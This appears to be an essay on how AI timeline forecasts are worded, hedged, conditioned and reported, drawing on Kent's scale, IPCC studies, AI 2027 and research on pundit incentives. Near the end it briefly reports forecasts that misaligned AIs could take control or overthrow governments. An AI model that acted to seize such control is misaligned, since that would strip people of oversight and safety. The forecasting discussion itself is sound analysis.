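Sherman Kent ran the office that wrote the American government's intelligence estimates. In 1951, the office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

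Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* and proposed a standard scale:

- "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points.
- "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12.
- "Chances about even" meant 50%, give or take about 10.
- "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10.
- "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5.

The scale has no words for probabilities between 12% and 20%, or between 60% and 63%. A larger difficulty for Kent was that some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought numbers gave a false impression of precision. His scale did not become standard, and American intelligence agencies later adopted other bands. Since 2015 they have used "likely" to mean 55–80%, whereas the IPCC uses it to mean at least 66%. A forecaster who uses the word therefore has to say whose scale she is using.

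If Amodei was using Kent's scale when he said "almost certainly no later than 2030", his odds could have been between about 7 to 1 and 99 to 1. A commenter on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* recommended that forecasters use a consistent set of probability words, and suggested Kent's approach as a starting point.

Readers don't always use a published scale. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed 223 people 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 reports and asked what probabilities the authors had meant. Some people saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range printed beside each term. Readers tended to place the terms too close to 50% even with the table, but printing the range in the sentence helped.

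Budescu and his colleagues published a much larger test in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable. Including numbers in the sentence again brought readers closer to the official meaning. These errors matter most for risks. Someone who reads "very likely" as 75% thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome won't happen, when the IPCC means at most 10%.

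### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander published *My AI Opinions* in June 2026 after someone misinterpreted his beliefs. He uses numbers throughout, first giving dates for AGI, with a median of 2034, then defining four later developments and estimating how long after AGI each will come.

| Development | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
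| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| An AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander omits the figure for one date because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of AI spreading through the workplace obsolete. This is sensible, since a forecast is of no use if its question will have stopped making sense by the date it covers.

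The estimates look alike but have very different support. Alexander supports the first row by comparing AI with personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. He calls the last row a "hand-wavey attempt" to multiply some of the others. These two rows would probably get different ratings on the IPCC's confidence scale, but the percentages alone do not show this.

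In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also explains that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project for his AGI dates, and that he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. He agrees with Lifland more often in conversation, and he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the search for better algorithms. He also has "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning that he gives some weight to how such predictions usually turn out, whatever he thinks of the arguments. His 2034 is therefore an all-things-considered belief, not independent support for Lifland's forecast.

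Alexander leaves a 25% chance for dates after 2045, partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". We can write such a reserve as a mixture. If a forecaster's model gives an event probability *p*, and she thinks there is a chance *r* that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would give the event probability *q*, her overall probability is

(1 − *r*) × *p* + *r* × *q*

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026. His model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Giving a 20% weight to a second view, with chances of 20% and 40% for the same dates, would have produced about the same result. The change doubled the probability of arrival after January 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

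Forecasters usually allow for errors in a model by moving their dates later, but a model's date can also be too late. In 2025, the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was too late and his correction increased the error. In January, Lifland had made the opposite correction for AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. He put his median a year and a half earlier than the model's because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy.

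### *AI 2027* as a scenario and a forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) combined two of the five kinds in *AI 2027*. They called their story "one of many possible futures", which fits a scenario, but they also called it their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. A scenario can be useful even if its writer considers it unlikely, as when a military planner writes about an invasion she doesn't expect. But because they presented *AI 2027* as a best guess, readers could reasonably take its dates as evidence of what the authors expected.

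The dates came from Kokotajlo's median forecast, which was 2027 when the group began writing but had moved to 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it "would be annoying". Alexander and others on the team had later medians, so he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures they considered possible. A reader who took 2027 for the group's median would think there was an even chance of events moving that fast, whereas Alexander's description implies about one chance in five.

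The exact story in *AI 2027* is far less likely still. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo called its probability "extremely small" and said that every added claim makes a story less likely. If a story has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. In *AI 2027*, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo said the group wasn't even confident that Vance would run.

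It would therefore be unfair to call the scenario a failure over one wrong detail, but we can still ask whether the important parts are happening, and how fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, while the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the group acknowledged a clearer miss on the prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips by mid-2026. The group thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. Its largest numerical error was in a survey measure of how much the public was thinking about AI.

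The authors did not state publicly in advance how closely events had to match the story for it to count as accurate, so critics can emphasise the parts about China and defenders the parts about coding.

Scenarios have uses besides accurate prediction. Kokotajlo says that writing one year by year makes him notice consequences he would otherwise miss. In one of the group's war games, players used advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. China and the United States could use it to check whether each other's leaders were keeping to a treaty, but presidents could also use it to test their own officials' loyalty. Both uses are worth knowing about even if nobody can say how probable such a lie detector is.

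### Dates that depend on a condition

The AI Futures Project has also changed the kind of forecast it makes. In its August update, the group said it had not been clear about whether it was predicting what would happen, or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its published materials implied the first, but some of the authors had been assuming the second. The group decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

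The group still calls its final forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that they include adjustments for what the model leaves out. Since August, however, they have deliberately left out the chance that governments or companies will slow AI down. A reader who wants to know when AI will arrive has to add this back:

overall chance = chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one + chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it

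Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Suppose a reader accepts this figure if there is no serious slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown before then, in which case she gives the automated coder a 20% chance of arriving in time. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. She agrees with Kokotajlo about the technology, but her probability is near the bottom of "likely" on the IPCC's scale, while his is "very likely".

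The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 had a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues left it out of their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the forecast meant a 60% chance, a reader who gave a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this would have an overall probability of 45%, so she would think the title was more likely to be wrong than right. The condition matters especially here because Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, so they hope the condition will turn out false.

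Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more conditional questions. They point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her decisions would change that chance. Two forecasts, one with a policy and one without, would be more useful, though she would need to interpret them carefully. Governments may be most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. Forecasters could then correctly expect AI to arrive sooner in futures with a slowdown than in futures without one, even if every slowdown delays it. The official needs to know what imposing the policy would change, and the difference between the two forecasts may not show that.

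The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. This condition is easier to remove, because the panel gave it an 80% chance. Without it, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 drops from 50% to about 40%, and their chance of AGI by 2039 drops from 25% to about 20%.

These answers also depend on the panel's own future opinion, because the question asks when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks her colleagues will take five more years to agree that it exists, should answer 2050. Asking about future opinions gives a vague event a definite resolution rule, but it can cause confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses another question to the same panel, which asked what share of its members would later say that AI most closely matched each of several scenarios.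 The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then later corrected its wording. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario with the fastest progress by 2030, which is not the same as a 23% chance of that scenario. If every expert were sure that progress would be moderate and that 23% of the panel would call it fast, the average answer would still be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing the fast scenario would be almost zero.

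### Labels and bets

Many bloggers who write about AI begin their posts with an "epistemic status", a short note on how much work went into the post and how confident they are in it, such as "rough guess after a weekend's reading". The AI Futures Project included a similar note, without that label, in its November update. The group wrote that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but that these were "very unlikely" to undermine the main conclusions.

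Such a label suggests how resilient the forecast is and whether its author would be surprised to find a mistake in it, which a probability can't do. But an author loses nothing by adding "low confidence" to a post that she hopes people will act on. A label at the top also covers every claim below it, although some may be much stronger than others. The AI Futures label is better than most because it could be shown to be wrong before anyone knows when AI will arrive. If someone found an error in the model that moved the group's dates by several years, the group would have been mistaken about the model's robustness.

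Bets give people a reason not to exaggerate. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance should be willing to risk $1 on it to win anything over $3, ignoring the costs of betting. If she refuses much better odds, listeners may wonder whether she believes the number. Several readers of Alexander's list responded by offering him bets.

A bet proposed by a reader in Astral Codex Ten's comments shows how hard it is to write one that tests the original claim. The reader argued that if Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, he should be willing to bet on employment in knowledge work starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. This assumed that if AI replaces half of these jobs in ten years, it replaces 5% of them each year. Alexander could reject the bet without doubting anything on his list, because he gave only a 50% chance that AI would do half of the jobs within ten years of being able to do most of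 them. If the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads that quickly. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first, so even then employment might hardly change in the first year or two.

Someone who bets on catastrophe also can't collect if they win. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first, so that Yudkowsky could use the money before any catastrophe. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

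However, the bet also works as a loan. Doubling $100 over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so anyone who would otherwise have borrowed at a higher rate could profit from accepting the bet, even if they thought the world was in no danger. The bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to commit publicly to the claim, but the amount of money involved is weak evidence of the probability he assigned to it.

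### Hedges that cost nothing

Some of these hedges could make it impossible to show that a forecast was wrong, because the forecaster would always have a reply. If a superhuman AI researcher does not arrive in 2027, the AI Futures Project could point to a slowdown. An author whose scenario fails can call it one of many possible futures, and someone who gave an event a 90% chance can say that the less likely outcome happened. Each of these replies may be honest and true.

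The problem is less serious for numerical hedges, because a scoring rule penalises unnecessary caution. A common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 90% chance would average 0.09, one who hedged by saying 50% every time would average 0.25, and one who was certain of all ten would average 0.10. A forecaster who said that each event "could well happen" can't be scored, so the rule can't penalise her caution.

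A forecast's condition also needs a rule for deciding whether it was met. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" would be much easier to check if the forecasters had said what counts as one, for instance a law or agreement that kept the leading companies from starting larger training runs for at least six months. They could also give the probability of such a slowdown, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did for its condition. Critics could then score that probability even if a slowdown voided the main forecast.

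When forecasters don't supply a rule, other people can propose one. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It restated the company's loose description as a claim that events could prove true or false, and set out what progress along the way would have to look like. It thought the prediction was unlikely to come true, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one at all. That credit matters because people who never make a definite prediction avoid this kind of criticism. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this is partly why so few people write scenarios, and that he expected plenty of criticism in 2027 for whatever his group had got wrong.

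## Which forecasters get heard, and what speaking publicly does to their views

Editors, producers and readers choose which forecasters to listen to, and forecasters know this when they decide what to say. The evidence comes from studies of political experts, economists and sports pundits, and from laboratory experiments, so applying it to AI forecasts takes some care.

### Fame and accuracy among political experts

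The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to predict political and economic events, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's summary of the book, Tetlock offered three outcomes for each question, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The study included 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site.

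On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and simple algorithms beat them. They may still have known something useful, because overconfidence can give a knowledgeable forecaster a bad score. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes 60% of the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time, but she always gives her choice a 90% chance and the other two 5% each. Her squared error, summed over the three outcomes, averages 0.695, where lower is better. Someone who gives every outcome one third scores 0.667, slightly better than she does. She would have averaged 0.56 if she had given her choice 60% and the others 20% each. Collins also notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that although the experts did badly, other people did worse.

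Tetlock wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* that his results put those who doubted the media "closer to the truth". Doubters could argue that the media chose guests who say what audiences want to hear. Before his study, it was also reasonable to expect famous experts to be more accurate, because the media might drop pundits with bad records. Marquette Law School summarises the finding more strongly, reporting that fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with famous experts doing worse, and that doctorates, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference.

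How the experts thought also mattered. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he said that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, but that their overall record was clearly worse. Both can be true. For example, a hedgehog who predicts ten unrelated upheavals, each with a 10% chance, should expect to be wrong about nine of them, but she has a 65% chance of being right about at least one, and people may remember her for it.

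Journalists also have reasons to prefer hedgehogs. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that for an expert who wants attention, "the right strategy is to be strident." The publisher De Gruyter Brill describes an inverse relationship between the signs of good judgement and the qualities the media value most in pundits. Even a moderate preference for hedgehogs can change what the public hears. If a fifth of experts are hedgehogs and producers are five times as likely to invite a hedgehog as any other expert, hedgehogs will make up 56% of the guests.

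Fame and inaccuracy may be correlated because producers choose overconfident people, or because frequent appearances make people overconfident. The correlation may be weaker in AI, where some of the most prominent forecasters run AI companies, see unreleased models and, by Todd's count, have recently been only slightly too optimistic. Fame is therefore a poor reason to trust a forecast, but not enough reason to reject one.

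### Why listeners prefer confident advisers

Experiments can separate confidence from the other qualities that make people famous. In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was fairly well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the second and third, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was.

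Preferring the more confident adviser can be reasonable, because someone who knows more about a stock can justifiably give probabilities closer to 0 or 100%. If both advisers were well calibrated, a client would be right to prefer the one who said 90% over the one who said 60%. But anyone can say 90%, so the client needs a record of past forecasts to tell knowledge from overconfidence, and no such record exists for AGI.

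*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found, in experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports, that people who tended to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when other cues suggested the situation was highly certain. Advisers could also seem more expert if their confidence varied between predictions, even when it was lower on average. This makes sense, because an adviser who says 90% about one stock and 55% about another appears to be distinguishing between them. A forecaster who only ever gives one date for AGI can't show that they make such distinctions.

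Students' ratings of imaginary advisers may not predict whom people follow in real life. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied real followers on Twitter. They collected more than a billion tweets around the 2012 American baseball playoffs and used a program to find 1.6 million predictions of who would win. The program classified predictions as confident if they used strong words, such as "destroy" rather than "beat".

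Smith and Wooten then estimated how confidence and accuracy related to an account's number of followers, after allowing for other differences such as the account's age and how often its owner tweeted.

| Type of pundit | Extra followers for always being confident | Extra followers for always being right |
|---|---|---|
| Professional (account verified by Twitter) | Almost 17% | 3.5% |
| Amateur who claimed expertise | Almost 20% | 7% |

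No pundit is always right, so the reward for accuracy is even smaller in practice. If the gain is proportional, a professional who went from being right 40% of the time to 60% would gain about 0.7%. Smith and Wooten also argue that television networks are not the main cause of pundits' confidence, because amateurs, who don't need a network's approval, had much the same incentive to be confident.

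The study probably underestimates how much followers value accuracy. People had built up their followings over years, but Smith and Wooten measured accuracy over a single set of playoffs. ESPN's main account made only 27 predictions in their sample. Someone who tossed a coin 30 times would often get 40% or 60% heads, so a follower might have been sensible to ignore such a short record. Pundits may also use stronger language because they have many followers. And strong language is an imprecise measure of confidence, since a fan who writes that his team will destroy its rivals may not believe it has a 95% chance of winning.

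### Economists who share the credit

Forecasters may change what they say if they know that audiences reward certain kinds of statement. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked what economists would predict if their employers valued publicity as well as accuracy. At the time, *Business Week* publicized the economist whose forecast had been closest the year before with an article and photograph, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for the winner. Reporters had reason not to embarrass the worst forecasters, because they wanted them to keep taking part.

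Suppose 20 economists are asked whether there will be a recession, and all of them think the chance is 10%. Those who answer correctly split one unit of credit equally. If the other nineteen say no, the last economist gets an average of 0.10 units by saying yes, because she has a 10% chance of keeping all the credit. If she also says no, she has a 90% chance of a one-twentieth share, which averages 0.045 units. She can therefore expect more than twice as much credit from saying yes, even though she thinks that answer is probably wrong.

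A second economist would then gain by switching to yes. She would have a 10% chance of half the credit, worth 0.05, instead of a 90% chance of a nineteenth, worth 0.047. A third would lose by switching, because a 10% chance of a third of the credit is worth only 0.033. The group therefore settles with two saying yes and eighteen saying no, and each expects to earn 0.05.

Laster and colleagues prove that, in general, when only publicity matters to forecasters, the share who predict each outcome equals its probability. A reader who counted all twenty answers could work out the 10% chance of a recession, but a reader who heard from one economist would get a flat yes or no, even though that economist believed the chance was 10%. If a recession came, journalists could find two economists who had predicted it with the same information as everyone else.

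A modest penalty for being wrong removes this effect. If the penalty is 0.07 for each wrong answer, the first economist to say yes expects 0.10 − 0.063 = 0.037, while joining the others gives her 0.045 − 0.007 = 0.038. The model therefore implies that economists whose employers care most about accuracy will stay near the consensus, while those who most need publicity will make the unusual forecasts.

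Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 organisations gave to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies use forecasts mainly for their own planning, and their forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, differed by an average of 0.82 points. Banks and securities firms fell in between.

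The consensus was also very hard to beat. Only one of the 38 firms with long records did better over the whole period, and the consensus error was 22% lower than the average firm's. Four firms beat the consensus in the first decade and ten in the second, but none did so in both. Chance alone would have led us to expect about one firm to do so, so there was little sign that success in one decade carried over to the next.

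These results fit the model, but they also have other possible explanations. Independent forecasters may have had less data and fewer staff, or may sincerely have disagreed more. Employer type explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus. Laster and colleagues describe the evidence for strategic behaviour as necessarily indirect, and accept that forecasters also genuinely disagree.

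They also mention a simpler possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis". A journalist who needs an optimist or a pessimist may call the person known for that view, whether or not that person has ever been right. In their own model, by contrast, an unusual forecast brings publicity only if it comes true. The Rolodex hypothesis seems to fit distant AI forecasts better. Someone who predicts AGI in 2045 can get attention for it now, but it will be almost twenty years before anyone can reward or penalise her for its accuracy.

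### Bold forecasts and cautious ones

Publicity isn't the only thing forecasters want. They also want a reputation for being well informed, and this can make them too cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compared the two incentives using one model. Every forecaster knows a public estimate, such as the consensus date of some event, and also has private evidence of her own. An honest forecaster averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. (Precision here is one divided by the variance.) If *r* is the precision of her own evidence divided by that of the public estimate, she should give her own evidence a weight of

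*r*/(1 + *r*)

Suppose the public estimate is 2040, her own evidence points to 2030, and they are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 2035.

In a contest with many entrants, where only the closest forecast wins, she should move further from the public estimate. Her rivals' forecasts cluster around 2040, so if she wins with an earlier date she will share the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly away from her best estimate hardly lowers her chance of being right, but it immediately reduces the competition. When everyone reasons this way, the weight on private evidence becomes

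(√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*)/2

which is 62% in this example, so she announces late 2033.

If she cares about her reputation instead, she may shift her forecast the other way, toward the public estimate. Suppose the audience assumes she is honest, works out from her forecast what her private evidence must have been, and later compares that evidence with what happened. She expects the event in 2035, so she wants the audience to think her evidence pointed to 2035, when it really pointed to 2030. An honest person with evidence for 2035 would average it with the public estimate, so she announces mid-2037. Her forecast gives her real evidence a weight of 25%, which is the square of the 50% weight an honest forecast would give it.

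| Precision of her own evidence | Honest weight on it | Weight in a contest | Weight to impress a trusting audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the public estimate's | 10% | 28% | 1% |
| The same | 50% | 62% | 25% |
| Nine times the public estimate's | 90% | 91% | 81% |

Incentives distort forecasts most, proportionally, when the public estimate is much more precise than the forecaster's private evidence. She then almost triples the weight she gives her own evidence if she is competing in a contest, and almost ignores it if she is protecting her reputation. Where the public evidence is weak, as it is for AGI, both incentives should distort forecasts less. But the distortion could return if forecasters treated a dominant public opinion as more precise than it was.

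An audience that understands a forecaster's reputational incentive won't take her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then can't convey everything they know. In one version of the model, forecasters can credibly say only "high" or "low", which is less informative than an honest number but not biased towards the consensus.

Economists can test for exaggeration by checking whether forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high and forecasts below it too low. Most studies find this pattern, and Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the evidence strongest for stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found it in forecasts of interest rates on American government debt. As Laster and colleagues report, when a forecaster went 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) above the previous month's consensus, an average of 5.6 to 7.9 of those points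 were error. A reader could have improved such a forecast by moving it more than halfway back to the consensus.

Forecasters who sincerely overestimate the strength of their own evidence would make the same errors as strategic ones, so the pattern does not show that these forecasters were being strategic. Ehrbeck and Waldmann preferred the explanation that they were sincere. Other economists doubt that the bias is statistically reliable, because an unexpected shock makes all forecasters wrong together, and the data therefore contain less independent information than they seem to.

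Concern for reputation can also push forecasters either toward the consensus or away from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that forecasters are cautious assumes that they know no more about their own ability than the audience does. A forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to exaggerate how much she disagrees with the consensus, because better-informed people differ from it more on average. This could help explain why older economists depart from the consensus more than younger ones.

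Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory experiment, described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Some participants reported on an uncertain event, and others judged how well informed the reporters were. Reporters were more truthful when the event was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and when the people judging them expected the truth. But participants behaved in two ways that the standard theory does not predict, so the theory is at best an incomplete account of how reputation affects people.

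Some surveys of economists hide who gave each forecast to reduce the incentives that come with being named. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of one such survey which found that its participants faced much the same incentives as named economists, possibly because professionals give surveys the same numbers they have already sold to clients. AI researchers may similarly answer an anonymous survey with views they have already defended under their own names.

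### Defending a view already stated

Forecasters can also change how they think after they speak. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested this in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), with 325 people and four political issues: affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts about each issue before stating a view, and half did so afterwards. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know.

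The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called the death penalty barbaric got 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person got 3. Higher scores required the writer to connect such considerations.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before stating a view | Thoughts written after stating a view |
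|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown politics | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to defend their views to a stranger made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, but more simply if they had. Those who had taken a position mostly listed reasons why they were right. Stating a view anonymously had no significant effect, so the simpler thinking depended on both taking a position and having to defend it.

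People who thought first also shifted their views towards those of an audience whose politics they knew. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, those who expected no discussion averaged 4.80, those who expected to talk with a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected to talk with a conservative averaged 4.37. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that some such changes are "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their old view when the audience leaves. In other cases, people change their views without realising it.

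The experiment is good evidence that the order matters, because the researchers assigned people to each condition at random. It is less clear how well the result applies to forecasting. The participants were mostly liberal, and they gave opinions about policies rather than estimating probabilities. The average scores were all near the bottom of the scale, so even the most thoughtful group rarely went beyond acknowledging another side. Complex thinking also does not guarantee accuracy, since someone can list arguments on both sides and still choose an inaccurate probability.

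A National Academies review cites studies in which people gave better-calibrated probabilities when they had to answer for them. It also cites studies in which accountability made people more defensive or more reluctant to give up a failing investment. In one experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

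An organiser who wants careful AI forecasts could ask people to write down their reasons before they choose a date, and tell them they will have to explain those reasons to someone whose views they don't know. Well-known forecasters, by contrast, have usually already published a date and know what their audience thinks of it. They can still change their minds, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues have repeatedly done. Kokotajlo's group publishes probabilities and updates them regularly, which may help, because lowering a forecast from 55% to 45% feels less like admitting a mistake than withdrawing a firm prediction does.

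### What it costs to state uncertainty

Forecasters may lose only a little of their audience's trust by giving honest ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five large studies that varied the topic, the amount of uncertainty and how it was expressed. People noticed the uncertainty, except when the only sign of it was a word such as "about" or "estimated". The uncertainty slightly reduced their trust in the numbers, but the researchers found little evidence that stating it numerically backfires.

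A later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), compared numerical ranges with general statements that some uncertainty existed. The general statements reduced trust in the information more than the ranges did. They also reduced trust in the source, but only in the first study. The researchers suggest that people who know how large the uncertainty is should not give a vague warning instead. On this evidence, an AI forecaster would do better to give an 80% interval than to say the date is "highly uncertain".

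The average reaction to stated uncertainty can hide a minority who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of how the public responded to ranges for environmental health risks. Depending on the study, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. That minority may matter a lot to a forecaster if it includes the official or editor she needs to persuade.

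These results are compatible with the preference for confident advisers, because the studies measured different things. Van der Bles and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a figure they were shown. The students in Price and Stone's study compared two advisers, and Twitter users chose from thousands of accounts. A reader may completely trust a wide range and still not share it, so a forecaster who gives one could lose very little trust but reach a much smaller audience.

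Van der Bles and colleagues also studied facts about the present. Readers who see a margin of error around the number of unemployed people learn that the measurement is imperfect, and the margin is usually small compared with the number. Ord's range is much wider, from 3 years to 100. Some readers might take a range that wide as an honest account of the evidence, while others might conclude that he had told them nothing. We can't learn from studies of unemployment figures how many would react each way.

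## How interviews, headlines, scenarios and surveys change what people say about AI

Most people learn of a forecast from an interviewer's introduction, a headline, a story or a survey result, and each has room for only part of what the forecaster thinks. In several recent cases the forecaster's own words are also public, so we can compare the two versions.

### Interviews

In the podcast episode of 27 November 2026, Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo began his reply by saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He thought that unless the AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control, and misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, would be "running the show" by then.

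This claim is much narrower, because it depends on what the companies do and because people could lose control without dying. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that the companies won't slow down, a 70% chance that people lose control if the companies don't slow down, and a 60% chance that the AIs then kill everyone within a few years. She would agree with Kokotajlo's reply, but her chance of everyone dying in this way would be about 32%.

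Patel's written summary also differs from what Kokotajlo said early in the conversation. In the summary, Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Early on, he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, and expected superintelligence to come after it. By those estimates, superintelligence in 2027 can't be more likely than full automation, so its probability is barely above 50% at most. The summary describes the end of the conversation, when the guests made predictions for 2027, and Kokotajlo may have spoken more firmly there. But "expects" could mean 51% or 95%, and many readers would guess closer to 95%.

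Erdil's position also changed slightly in the summary. He said that a runaway feedback loop in AI research was "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years, and the summary gives around 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, it is less than three times 20% but more than five times 10%. Patel's remark that the two probabilities are not hugely different is therefore easier to accept if Erdil's figure is 20%.

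The conversation also brought out agreement that a comparison of their probabilities would not have shown. Patel had expected a debate, but the two men agreed on much more than he thought they would. Both thought even Erdil's probability was high enough that governments need a realistic plan for AI that could transform the world. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty on superintelligence. Because Kokotajlo heard the introduction, he could correct it within minutes, which someone described in a newspaper usually can't do.

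Eleven days earlier, Patel had published an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. After Christiano's name, the title reads "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" (Patel, 2026). Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. The title is accurate, but "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. A reader might not realise that Christiano thought superintelligence was about twice as likely to take longer than a year as to arrive within one. Patel's summary, just below the title, gives both the probability and the condition.

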